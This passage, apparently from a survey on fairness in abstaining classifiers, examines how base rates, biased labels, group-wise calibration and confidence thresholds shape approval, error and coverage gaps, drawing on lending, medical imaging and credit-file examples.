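| Group B | 8 | 12 | 8 | 72 | 20% | 10% |

The difference in approval rates shrinks slightly, from 20 points to 18.6, but the ratio falls from 0.50 to 0.35. Among people who get an answer, members of B are now about a third as likely to be approved as members of A, down from half as likely. The reverse can happen when both rates rise. If they go from 60% and 40% to 90% and 65%, the ratio improves from 0.67 to 0.72 while the difference grows from 20 points to 25. A study that reports only one of the two measures can therefore mislead readers.

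### Why accuracy alone does not close the gap

Abstaining removes mistakes, and it might seem that removing enough of them would eventually equalize the approval rates. It would not if the base rates differ. A group's approval rate can differ from its base rate only through mistakes, since wrong approvals push it up and wrong refusals push it down. The distance between the two rates therefore cannot exceed the group's error rate. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, used this step to prove that if two groups have equal approval rates, their error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates. Without the assumption of equal approval rates, the same proof gives

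$$|\pi_A-\pi_B|\le |\text{outcome gap}|+\text{error}_A+\text{error}_B,$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the base rates. As the errors shrink to zero, the outcome gap approaches the base-rate gap, and a perfect predictor reproduces it exactly.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) lists the recorded base rates in several datasets that fairness researchers often use. The last two columns below, calculated from those rates, give the gap and ratio that a perfect predictor would produce.

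| Dataset and favourable label | Base rates | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census), income above $50,000 | men 31.3%, women 11.4% | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| German credit, good risk | over 25: 72.8%; 25 or under: 57.9% | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS (US defendants), no reoffence | white 60.9%, Black 47.7% | 0.13 | 0.78 |

A model that got every recorded label right would miss the 0.8 ratio on all three datasets. If a model approved men and women at equal rates on Adult, its error rates for the two groups would add up to at least 20%, so at least one group would have an error rate of 10% or more. Errors can also make the gap larger than the difference in base rates. On COMPAS, Ceccon and colleagues' logistic regression had an outcome gap of 0.26 when it made a prediction for every case. Better accuracy could shrink that gap, but only towards the base-rate difference of 0.13.

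Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, split the difference between two groups' scores into three parts. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula becomes

$$\pi_A(\text{TPR}_A-\text{TPR}_B)+(1-\pi_A)(\text{FPR}_A-\text{FPR}_B)+(\pi_A-\pi_B)(\text{TPR}_B-\text{FPR}_B).$$

The first two parts come from error gaps. The third is the base-rate gap multiplied by how well the model separates B's repayers from B's defaulters. For the lender with base rates of 0.60 and 0.40, the parts at full coverage are 0.06, 0.04 and 0.10, which add up to the lender's outcome gap of 0.20.

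When a model abstains, every term in the formula, including the base rates, refers only to answered cases. After that lender's model abstained, the parts were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06. The model had become better at separating B's repayers from its defaulters (TPR minus FPR rose from 0.5 to 0.6), which by itself would have raised the last part to 0.12. But 30 of the 40 people dropped from B were defaulters, which halved the base-rate gap among the answered cases, so the last part fell. The approval-rate gap therefore narrowed mainly because the mix of answered cases changed.

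### If the recorded labels are biased

The base-rate argument relies on the recorded labels being correct. Suppose 60% of each group would repay, but the records list a quarter of group B's repayers as defaulters. The recorded base rates are then 0.60 for A and 0.45 for B. A model that matched the records perfectly would have an outcome gap of 0.15 and no measured error gap, but it would refuse a quarter of B's creditworthy applicants.

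This is a realistic worry for loan applications, which *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) names as an area where human biases often contaminate the labels. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that papers often acknowledge possible label bias but rarely measure it. Lenders also have no repayment record for the people they refused, so they can calculate the outcome gap for all their applicants but not the base rates. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what can be learned about accuracy and fairness when outcomes are missing for some cases.

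Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested how biased labels affect a model. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme and treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale of 4 to 20, as correct. They raised men's scores and lowered women's by up to 2.5 points on average, and trained a model on the altered scores to pick the top 20% of applicants. As the alteration grew, the share of women picked fell to effectively zero, and the average original score of those picked also fell. Gender was not an input to the model, but it could be inferred almost perfectly from the application text.

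Ceccon and colleagues changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones in the training data of real datasets, and left the test data unchanged. Their logistic regression had the following outcome gaps.

| Share of favourable labels changed | Adult (gender) | German credit (age) | COMPAS (race) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
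| 80% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The outcome gap grew on most datasets but eventually shrank on COMPAS, which shows that a smaller gap can mean both groups are worse off. The other information in COMPAS is a weak guide to race, so the altered labels made the model harsher on both groups. With all the labels changed, another type of model, a support vector classifier, had a gap of zero because it no longer gave a favourable prediction to anyone in either group who had not reoffended.

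Label bias also changes which cases look uncertain. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's group and true label. The recorded probability of repaying is then a linear function of the true probability. In the example where the records list a quarter of B's repayers as defaulters, the recorded probability for B is 0.75 times the true one. If the features reveal group membership, a model that learns the records well will give a score of about 0.68 to a member of B whose true chance of repaying is 0.9. A lender that abstains on scores between 0.3 and 0.7 would approve a member of A with the same true chance but give the member of B no answer.

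A stricter threshold makes this worse. Under Chow's rule with $d=0.2$, the model approves only applicants who score above 0.8, but even a member of B who is certain to repay scores 0.75. At full coverage, the model would approve every member of B whose true chance of repaying is above two thirds. If it abstained, it would approve none of them, though its accuracy measured against the records would still rise.

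Correcting for this kind of bias does not change how applicants rank within a group, so, as Favier and colleagues point out, it amounts to using different thresholds for different groups. In the example, a threshold of 0.375 for B would match a true probability of 0.5. But many patterns of bias could have produced the same records, so the data alone cannot determine the right thresholds. The data can sometimes rule out this kind of bias. If each group includes some types of applicant who almost always repay and others who almost never do, random mislabelling cannot explain the base-rate gap, because it would have left no type with such consistent records.

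When recorded labels are biased, a fairness constraint can raise accuracy on the true labels. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) considers two groups, A and B, with equal true base rates, where the best possible rule approves the same share of each and is equally accurate for both. Suppose 80% of the members of B whom that rule would approve do repay, but the records list 40% of B's repayers as defaulters. Only 48% of the members the rule would approve then appear to have repaid, so a model trained to minimize recorded errors refuses everyone in B. Blum and Stangl proved that requiring equal true positive rates for the two groups recovers the best rule if the labels are not too noisy and group A is large enough. This works because the mislabelling is random, so the repayers still recorded correctly are a representative sample of B's repayers. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints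 Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) extends the result to abstaining classifiers, provided that the best abstaining rule has equal true positive rates on the cases it answers.

The right constraint depends on the direction of the bias. If the records list defaulters as repayers, the measured true positive rate includes people who did not repay. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) found that equal approval rates are robust to both types of labelling bias it studied, while equal true positive rates fail under one of them. However, Blum and Stangl found that requiring equal approval rates recovers the best rule under narrower conditions than requiring equal true positive rates. Equal approval rates can also do harm if the groups really differ. Isley and colleagues note that if female applicants are better qualified on average, admitting men and women at the same rate penalizes women.

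## Error rates: how abstaining can widen the accuracy gap

Abstaining on uncertain cases usually makes a model more accurate overall, but accuracy can rise far more for some groups than for others, and it can fall for a few. Most later work on this problem builds on Jones and colleagues, who measured how much each group's accuracy improved when standard image and text classifiers abstained using the same threshold for every group.

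### Worst groups on five datasets

Jones and colleagues chose datasets on which models were known to learn a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that holds in most of the training data but not in every case. In the celebrity photographs of CelebA, for example, most people with blond hair are women. A model learning to recognise hair colour can use gender as a shortcut, and it will then do badly on blond men. Each group in the study combines a true label (such as blond) with a spuriously correlated attribute (such as male). The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy at full coverage, and it tends to be the rarest.

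| Dataset | Task | Usual worst group | Its share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Blond men | 1,387 of 162,770 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Waterbirds pictured on land | 56 of 4,795 |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung on a chest X-ray | Patients with fluid but no support device | 5,467 of 112,100 |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comment or not | Toxic comments that mention Christianity | 2,446 of 269,038 |

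In the fifth dataset, MultiNLI, the model has to work out the logical relation between the two sentences in each pair. The misleading attribute is the presence of negation words.

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. On CelebA, accuracy fell for the worst group, blond men, because the model was more likely to be wrong about them when it was more confident. On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose a little at some coverage levels and fell at others. On MultiNLI it rose steadily, from 65% at full coverage to 75% at 50% coverage, but accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. Abstaining cut that group's error rate by more than three quarters and the worst group's by less than a third, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. Measuring confidence by Monte Carlo dropout instead of the softmax response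 gave similar results, if anything slightly worse.

The X-ray result matters most in practice. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses patients without a tube, some of whom nobody has diagnosed or treated yet. However, Jones and colleagues had selected the training images so that the fluid label and the device label matched in 90% of them, which made the tube a more reliable shortcut than it is in the full dataset.

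### Why accuracy can fall as a model abstains

To explain these results, Jones and colleagues used the *margin* of each case. This is the model's confidence $c(x)$, counted as positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. A model with threshold $\tau$ gives no answer when the margin is between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If $F(m)$ is the share of cases with a margin of at most $m$, the model answers a share $1-F(\tau)$ of all cases correctly and a share $F(-\tau)$ wrongly. Its selective accuracy is therefore

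$$A(\tau)=\frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau)+1-F(\tau)}.$$

The same formula holds within a group, with $F$ computed from that group's cases. Suppose the margins in three groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 1, 0.25 and −0.25. Thresholds of 0.5 and 1 correspond to stated probabilities of 0.73 and 0.88.

| Mean margin | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy at $\tau=0.5$ | Accuracy at $\tau=1$ | Coverage at $\tau=1$ |
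|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 91.2% | 95.6% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 63.9% | 68.2% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 36.1% | 31.8% | 33% |

If nine tenths of the population had a mean margin of 1 and the other tenth had a mean margin of −0.25, abstaining at $\tau=1$ would raise overall accuracy from 80% to 91% but lower the smaller group's accuracy by eight points. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that drop.

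The pattern follows from the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Among cases with confidence $c$, this ratio is the height of the bell curve at $c$ divided by its height at $-c$. For a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $\mu$, it equals $e^{2\mu c}$. With a mean of 1, answers at $c=1$ are right 88% of the time, which matches the model's stated probability. With a mean of 0.25, they are right 62% of the time, so the model is overconfident about this group. With a mean of −0.25, the ratio falls as confidence rises, and only 38% of answers at $c=1$ are right.

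Jones and colleagues proved a more general version for any margin distribution that is symmetric about its mean and *left-log-concave*, meaning that the logarithm of $F$ is concave up to the mean. As the threshold rises, accuracy never falls if it was at least one half at full coverage, and never rises if it was below one half.

Log-concavity requires that each further step out into the left tail leave behind a larger share of the remaining cases than the step before. When most answers are right, confident mistakes lie further out in a tail than confident correct answers, so raising the threshold removes mistakes at a faster rate, but when most answers are wrong, the correct answers lie further out and are removed faster. Gaussian distributions meet the condition, and so does an even mixture of two Gaussians with equal spread.

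Real margin distributions are often skewed, and a second theorem covers some of these cases. If abstaining more raises accuracy for a symmetric distribution, it also does so after that distribution is skewed to the right, towards correct answers. But the worst groups on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device started above 50% accuracy and had margins skewed to the left. Their accuracy rose and then fell as the models abstained more, which neither theorem explains.

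The theorems also describe each group's accuracy separately, so they do not establish whether the gap grows or shrinks. In the Gaussian example, the gap between the groups with means of 1 and 0.25 grows from 24 points to 27 at $\tau=1$, then falls to about 23 at $\tau=2$, where the model answers 16% of the first group and 5% of the second.

### A comparison that ignores groups

Accuracy gaps could widen just because some groups had more mistakes to remove than others. To check for this, Jones and colleagues compared each model with a *group-agnostic reference*, which keeps as many right and wrong answers as the abstaining model but picks them at random from the model's answers at full coverage. The share of correct answers kept is therefore the same in every group, as is the share of mistakes kept. Nobody could use this as a real abstention rule, since it requires knowing which answers are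 right.

Suppose 90% of people belong to the group with a mean margin of 1 and 10% to the group with a mean margin of 0.25. At $\tau=1$, the model keeps 58% of its correct answers and 17% of its mistakes overall. If it kept the same shares in each group, the groups' accuracies would be 94.8% and 83.6%, and the gap would shrink from 24 points to 11. But in the smaller group it keeps 38% of its correct answers and 26% of its mistakes, so the gap widens to 27 points.

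On all five datasets, the models were substantially less accurate on the worst group than this reference. They fell even further short of a "Robin Hood" reference, which makes the groups' accuracies as close as possible while keeping the same numbers of right and wrong answers.

Jones and colleagues also derived a condition that a model must meet to do at least as well as the group-agnostic reference at every threshold, provided that all groups start with more than 50% accuracy:

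$$\frac{f_{\text{others}}(0)}{f_{\text{worst}}(0)}\le\frac{e_{\text{others}}}{e_{\text{worst}}}.$$

Here $e$ is a group's error rate at full coverage, and $f(0)$ is the density of its margins at zero, which measures how common predictions that are about as likely to be wrong as right are in the group. The model abstains on these cases first. Rearranged, the condition is that $f(0)/e$ must be at least as large for the worst group as for the others, so that the first abstentions remove at least as large a share of that group's mistakes.

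This condition is hard to satisfy when the initial gap is large. If the worst group has an error rate of 40% and everyone else has 5%, the worst group needs at least eight times as many near coin-toss predictions per person. In the Gaussian example, the left side is 0.63 and the right side is 0.40, so the model fails the test. For the model to pass with the same full-coverage accuracy, the weaker group's margins would need a standard deviation of at most 0.63 instead of 1. If the other group's error rate were 5%, the limit would be 0.47.

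Margins on real data tended to have the wrong shape for the model to beat the reference. On Waterbirds, the worst group's margins were more spread out than the other groups' rather than less. On CheXpert-device, they looked roughly like the average distribution shifted left. Jones and colleagues proved that when the distributions are log-concave and differ only by such a shift, the model does no better than the reference at any threshold.

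### Training for the worst group

Since the trouble grows with the initial gap, Jones and colleagues tried to reduce that gap before letting the model abstain. They used *group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all training cases, so a group that makes up 1% of the data has little influence. Group DRO minimizes the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

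$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\mid G=g\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\ell$ for its loss on one case.

The resulting models had much smaller accuracy gaps at full coverage. Worst-group accuracy now rose consistently as they abstained, about as fast as under the group-agnostic reference, though it still fell slightly short of the reference on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Accuracy still dropped for two MultiNLI groups at very low coverage, but the researchers found that 17 of the 20 most confident examples from those groups were mislabeled in the dataset.

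Group DRO requires the group of each training case, though not of new cases. To use it, a lender would need records of its past borrowers' race or sex. The method is also designed only to equalize losses between groups, while the effect of abstaining depends on their margin distributions. Jones and colleagues found that group DRO made these distributions more alike too, but its objective doesn't guarantee that.

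### From label groups to demographic groups

Later papers often cite these results as a warning about demographic groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* applies this warning to credit and reoffending decisions under UK law, using hypothetical cases. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* is motivated by the concern that abstaining reduces errors only for majority groups. But blond men differ from a demographic group such as men because they all have the same true label, which changes what the group's accuracy measures. Sahoo and colleagues use the Waterbirds groups to study uneven coverage in vision-language models.

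Consider 1,000 men in a set of photographs and a model whose scores are perfectly calibrated for men.

| Score for "blond" | Men | Actually blond | Prediction | Answered at 0.7 confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 900 | 18 | Not blond | Yes |
| 0.4 | 50 | 20 | Not blond | No |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | Blond | No |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | Blond | Yes |

When the model never abstains, it classifies 94.5% of men and 46% of blond men correctly. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.7, its accuracy rises to 97.9% for men but falls to 33% for blond men. Accuracy for blond men falls even though the model's probabilities are correct, because blond men are rare and most of the answers it still gives are "not blond".

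A drop in accuracy on men whose true label is positive is a drop in the true positive rate for men. Likewise, a lender's applicants in group B who repay are defined by both a label and an attribute, and equal opportunity compares groups defined this way. The results of Jones and colleagues therefore apply directly to gaps in true and false positive rates, and only indirectly to gaps in plain accuracy.

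If a model's probabilities are calibrated within each group, raising the confidence threshold never lowers any group's accuracy on the predictions the model makes. Each group's accuracy also lies between the threshold and 100%, so a model that answers only when its confidence is above 0.9 can have an accuracy gap of at most 10 points. A larger gap would mean that the model is overconfident for at least one group. Such overconfidence does occur, but only measurement can show whether it differs by race, sex or age.

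### Measurements by age, sex and race

Few studies have tested this directly, and their results conflict. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023) classified photographs of skin lesions into eight types and compared patients aged 60 or over with younger ones. They measured uncertainty by combining an ensemble of three networks with Monte Carlo dropout, and removed the most uncertain predictions step by step.

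With ordinary training, the accuracy gap between the age groups started large and narrowed as the model abstained more often, while accuracy rose in both groups. The model made more mistakes in one age group, but its confidence in those mistakes was lower. Results were similar when comparing the sexes. This pattern is the opposite of the one on MultiNLI.

Mehta and colleagues also trained a model on equal numbers of images from each age group. Its accuracy gap was smaller at full coverage, but it widened as they removed uncertain predictions. This is some evidence against the idea that equal accuracy at the start leads to equal gains from abstaining. However, balancing the data also meant discarding images, and the balanced model was less accurate for both groups, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing. With group DRO, the gap narrowed for some lesion types but grew slightly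 for overall accuracy and for dermatofibroma. Dermatofibroma is rare, with just 24 test images per age group, so one more mistake shifts a group's accuracy by about four points.

On a second task, Mehta and colleagues predicted scores on two cognitive tests from the brain scans of 865 people, some of whom had Alzheimer's disease. Under ordinary training, removing uncertain predictions narrowed the error gap between people under 70 and older people for one test but not the other. The gap widened for both tests with balanced data and narrowed with group DRO. The best training method for one task was therefore a doubtful choice for the other.

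In hospital data, the results were less favourable for one age group. Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout (2026), in *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data*, predicted deaths in intensive care from patient records and chest X-rays. They measured the AUROC, which here is the chance that a patient who died had a higher risk score than one who survived. They also averaged the AUROC over many thresholds, from no abstention to abstention on 99% of patients.

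| | All patients | Aged 18–45 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, full coverage | 0.819 | 0.803 | 0.016 |
| Standard model, average over thresholds | 0.659 | 0.559 | 0.100 |
| New model, full coverage | 0.835 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| New model, average over thresholds | 0.857 | 0.723 | 0.134 |

The models performed close to their average on the youngest patients when they made predictions for everyone, but well below it once they could abstain. The gap between men and women did not widen. The new model, trained to be less certain about corrupted or mismatched data, had better averages than the standard model both overall and for the youngest patients, but the youngest patients' shortfall was larger. These figures measure how well the models rank patients rather than how often they are wrong. They are also fragile, because only about 12 of the 1,242 test patients remain at the highest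 threshold.

*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* describes a system that divides a tissue slide into small tiles and ignores the ambiguous ones. Its accuracy gap between racial groups was 38.1% smaller than a standard network's on one collection of slides and 78.3% smaller on another. Removing tiles at random did not help much. The system still diagnoses every patient, so this is evidence about filtering the input to a prediction, not about withholding the prediction. The underlying network also differed from the standard one, which may account for part of the improvement.

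### How uncertainty produces unequal false negatives

The results so far depend on how well a model's confidence predicts its mistakes in each group. *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) describes a source of error gaps that remains even when the model's scores are as good as the data allow.

Suppose each loan applicant has an ability to repay, $A$, and repays if $A$ is above zero. The lender sees only the applicant's file and computes from it the best possible estimate of ability, the score $S$. Ability is the score plus an error that cannot be predicted from the file. The files account for the difference in average ability between the groups, so knowing an applicant's group would not improve the estimate, and two applicants with the same score have the same expected ability whatever their groups.

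The reverse does not hold. Two people with the same ability can expect different scores if their groups have different averages. When the scores and errors follow bell curves, a person of ability $a$ in group $G$ has an expected score of

$$E[S\mid A=a,G]=(1-\gamma)\mu_G+\gamma a,$$

where $\mu_G$ is the group's average ability and $\gamma$ is the share of the variation in ability that the files explain. Take two applicants who both have an ability of 1, from groups with averages of 1 and 0. If the files explain half the variation, their expected scores are 1 and 0.5. If the files explain 90%, the scores are 1 and 0.9. The less the lender knows, the more each score shrinks towards the group's average, and a shared cut-off then refuses more of the creditworthy people in the group with the lower average.

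Reich proved a result that does not assume bell curves. Suppose the groups have different base rates and the lender wrongly approves some people and wrongly refuses others in each group. The group with the lower base rate can have a true positive rate at least as high as the other's only if one of two conditions holds. Either its members make up a larger share of the people approved than of the people who would repay, or the lender's decisions about them are more accurate, meaning that a larger share of its refusals is correct and its approvals are correct at least as often.

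To test the idea, Reich used US census survey data to predict who would keep up with rent, mortgage and utility payments two years later. The model used only assets, debt and monthly income, yet its true positive and false positive rates were both lower for people with at most a high-school education than for people with more education.

Reich does not consider abstention, but it is easy to add to the model. Let the groups have average abilities of 0.5 and −0.5, and let the scores and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1. Then 64% of the higher group and 36% of the lower group would repay. The lender abstains when it is not sure enough of the outcome, and otherwise approves anyone with a positive score.

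| Lender answers | Coverage, either group | Accuracy, either group | True positive rate, higher group | True positive rate, lower group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 77% | 86% | 61% | 25 points |
| When at least 69% sure | 66% | 86% | 94% | 67% | 27 points |
| When at least 84% sure | 38% | 93% | 98% | 74% | 24 points |

In every row, the two groups have equal coverage and equal accuracy, and the probabilities are correct for both, but the gap in true positive rates hardly changes. Among repayers who get an answer, the lender wrongly refuses 39% of the lower group and 14% of the higher group at first, and 26% and 2% under the strictest rule. Abstaining prevents wrong refusals of applicants whose scores are near the cut-off, but it adds no information to anyone's file, so a creditworthy person with a very poor file still gets a confident refusal.

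Hospital data show a similar pattern. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* reports the performance of a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. The admission rates below are calculated from the accuracy, sensitivity (the true positive rate) and false positive rate of the version without race as an input.

| Patients | Admission rate | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Accuracy |
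|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 44% | 65% | 17% | 75% |
| Asian | 31% | 58% | 10% | 80% |
| Other | 30% | 58% | 10% | 81% |
| Black | 28% | 54% | 11% | 79% |
| Hispanic | 25% | 49% | 10% | 80% |

The model tends to miss a larger share of admissions in groups with lower admission rates. Its accuracy is lowest for white patients, but its sensitivity is highest for them. Someone who audited only accuracy would therefore conclude that the model serves white patients worst.

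When the researchers added race as an input, sensitivity dropped to 43% for Black patients and 39% for Hispanic patients, while accuracy barely changed. This fits the shrinkage formula if the records alone do not fully explain the differences in admission rates, since a model given a patient's race can pull the score further towards that group's average. Reich argues that leaving out group identifiers generally does not remove the disparity and can make it worse. In this case, leaving out race reduced the disparity but did not bring it close to zero.

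As a remedy, Reich proposes collecting more information about people in the group with the lower average, which she calls "affirmative information". This raises $\gamma$ for that group, so the scores of its creditworthy members move closer to their true ability.

Some error gaps have causes other than a shortage of information about one group. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared patient groups across 117 chest X-ray models, each with one decision threshold for all patients. Within each of two hospitals, no model had a statistically significant difference between racial groups in AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks images with a finding above images without it. But false positive rates differed significantly in 107 of the models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median difference between the groups with the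 highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 clear X-rays at the first hospital and 6 at the second. The gaps persisted in further models built on networks trained on racially balanced data. However, the AUROC tests were not very sensitive, and at the first hospital they would typically have missed a difference smaller than about 0.08.

If a model ranks patients equally well in every group but raises more false alarms in some, this suggests that its scores for those groups are higher across the board. Lotfinia and colleagues did not let their models abstain, but a hypothetical example shows how abstaining could affect the gap. Suppose that healthy patients' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means of −1 in one group and −0.5 in the other, and that the model raises an alarm above zero. The false positive rates are 16% and 31%. If the model abstains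 on scores between −1 and 1, the rates among healthy patients who still get an answer fall to 4% and 18%. The gap narrows slightly, from 15 points to 13, but among these patients, those in the second group are now four times as likely as those in the first to get a false alarm, up from twice as likely without abstention. Raising the second group's decision threshold and abstention band by 0.5 would remove the difference without retraining the model.

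## Unequal abstention: which groups get no answer

In the example built on Reich's model, the lender answered both groups equally often, but only because one group's average ability was as far above the cut-off as the other's was below it. Few real groups are this symmetrical, so even a threshold that ignores group membership can leave far more people without an answer in one group than in another. Whether more data would help depends on the cause of the difference.

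### Why confidence differs between groups

Suppose that lender answers only when it is at least 84% sure whether an applicant will repay. Ability varies by the same amount within each of the three groups below, and the model's probabilities are correct for all of them.

| Group | Average ability | Share of the variation that the files explain | Would repay | Get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | half | 86% | 70% |
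| B | 0 | half | 50% | 32% |
| C | 0 | a fifth | 50% | 5% |

Groups A and B have equally informative files, but B's average ability is right at the cut-off, so more of its members have a predicted chance of repaying near 0.5. Group C has the same average as B but thinner files, so its scores cluster around that average and the model abstains on almost everyone. Thin files can also raise coverage. If the average ability were 2, 88% of a group with C's files would get an answer, compared with 84% of a group with B's, because the model would predict a fairly high chance of repaying for almost everyone.

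Training on more records of the same kind would not change these figures, because the scores are already the best estimates the files allow. A new kind of information about C's members could raise their coverage to B's 32%. Some uncertainty would remain whatever the lender collected, because nobody can know which applicants will fall ill next year. A group with less stable incomes has more of this uncertainty.

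More records of the same kind help when the uncertainty is epistemic. Broden, Simson and Kern (2026) note in *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness* that minority groups can face more epistemic uncertainty when the training data underrepresent them. A lender could test for this by adding records from the group in steps and checking whether coverage rises. The new records need correct labels, because if they list some repayers as defaulters, as in the earlier example, good applicants' scores will stay too close to the middle.

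Poor calibration within a group can also produce a coverage gap. Suppose 85% of a certain kind of applicant repay in both groups, but the model gives those in A a score of 0.85 and those in B a score of 0.65. With a threshold of 0.7, the model abstains on these applicants in B even though they are just as predictable as those in A. Repayment records from B would be enough to correct the scores. If the model is overconfident about B, its members get plenty of answers, but too many of those answers are wrong, and the coverage rate doesn't reveal the problem.

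### What equal coverage requires

A group's coverage at a threshold is the share of its confidence scores at or above that threshold. Sahoo and colleagues proved that the coverage gap between groups is zero at every threshold if and only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group membership. This is because groups whose coverage matches at every threshold must have identical distributions of scores. At a single threshold, coverage can match even when the distributions differ.

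When confidence is calibrated within each group, a group's average confidence equals its accuracy at full coverage. If confidence is also independent of group, the groups must be equally accurate. A model that is calibrated for both groups but more accurate for one must therefore have a coverage gap at some thresholds.

A second result links the gap to how the score ranks the groups. Let $A_g$ be the chance that a random member of group $g$ has a higher score than a random person outside it, and $\pi_g$ the group's share of the population. As the threshold moves from answering nobody to answering everyone, the group's coverage falls short of overall coverage by an average of

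$$(1-\pi_g)\left(\tfrac12-A_g\right).$$

A group that makes up a quarter of the population and has an $A_g$ of 0.3 falls short by 15 points on average. The shortfall at any one threshold may be larger or smaller.

Sahoo and colleagues tested how the choice of confidence score affects coverage in three vision-language models, which classify a photograph by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a car". They used the models as published, without further training. The models give each label a raw score, or logit. One confidence score, which may be called the *top-two margin*, is the highest logit minus the second highest. It differs from the signed margin that Jones and colleagues used. With two labels, the top-two margin ranks cases exactly as the softmax response does. The alternative, *maximum logit*, is the highest logit.

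The first dataset was Waterbirds, where each group is a type of bird on a land or water background. The second was NICO++, which has 60 object categories in six visual contexts. The table gives the results with the threshold set to target 80% coverage. The coverage gap here is overall coverage minus the lowest group coverage.

| Dataset and model | Gap with top-two margin | Change in gap with maximum logit | Change in overall error | Change in worst-group error |
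|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, OpenAI CLIP | 13.3 points | −9.1 | +2.3 | −2.0 |
| Waterbirds, LAION CLIP | 22.0 points | −17.9 | +1.9 | −0.3 |
| Waterbirds, SigLIP | 15.6 points | −9.4 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
| NICO++, OpenAI CLIP | 6.1 points | +0.3 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| NICO++, LAION CLIP | 7.3 points | −2.6 | +4.1 | +6.6 |
| NICO++, SigLIP | 9.6 points | −4.3 | +3.9 | +6.6 |

On Waterbirds, switching to maximum logit cut the gaps to between 4.0 and 6.2 points and raised overall error by 1.5 to 2.3 points. The changes in worst-group error were small enough to be due to chance. On NICO++, the same switch raised overall error by about twice as much, clearly raised error in the worst context, and did not narrow the gap for OpenAI's model.

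The difference on Waterbirds seems to come from the backgrounds. The top-two margin is large when the bird and its surroundings point to the same label, so the models abstain more often on birds in unusual surroundings. This held even among birds that the models classified correctly. Sahoo and colleagues also made 23,176 composite images by pasting the same birds onto new backgrounds. Switching between land and water changed the margin 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another background of the same type. Maximum logit adds half the top-two margin to the average of the two logits, and that average carries much less information about the background.

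A smaller coverage gap is easy to get, because a model that abstains at random has none on average. It also has no gain in accuracy. Sahoo and colleagues therefore compared each score with a randomized version of the top-two margin,

$$s_\lambda=(1-\lambda)F(\delta)+\lambda U,$$

where $F(\delta)$ is the margin converted to a rank between 0 and 1, $U$ is a random number in the same range and $\lambda$ sets the amount of noise. As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, the coverage gap tends to shrink while the error rate on answered cases rises. A new score is worth having only if it beats this trade. On Waterbirds, maximum logit had an error rate 2.1 to 3.3 points below that of the noisy margin at the same gap. With OpenAI's model on NICO++, some amount of noise did at least as well as maximum logit on both measures and better on one.

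The groups in these tests are types of background rather than people. Sahoo and colleagues warn against taking the results as evidence that systems for judging people abstain fairly.

### Credit files too thin to score

In credit scoring, many people get no answer. US scoring models give no score to someone whose credit file is *stale*, with no recent activity, or *insufficient*, with too few accounts or too short a payment history. Adults with no file at all are called "credit invisible". The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau first estimated the size of these groups in 2015, and later corrected those figures and added newer ones (CFPB, 2025).

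| Share of US adults | 2010, first estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Stale file | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Insufficient file | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| No file | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

The original data left out files that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so the first estimate counted many people as having no file when they had one without a score. A smaller correction raised the number of people counted as having no file, because the bureau stopped treating a file that contains only lenders' inquiries as a credit record. By 2020, about 7 million adults had no file, and roughly another 25 million had a file without a score.

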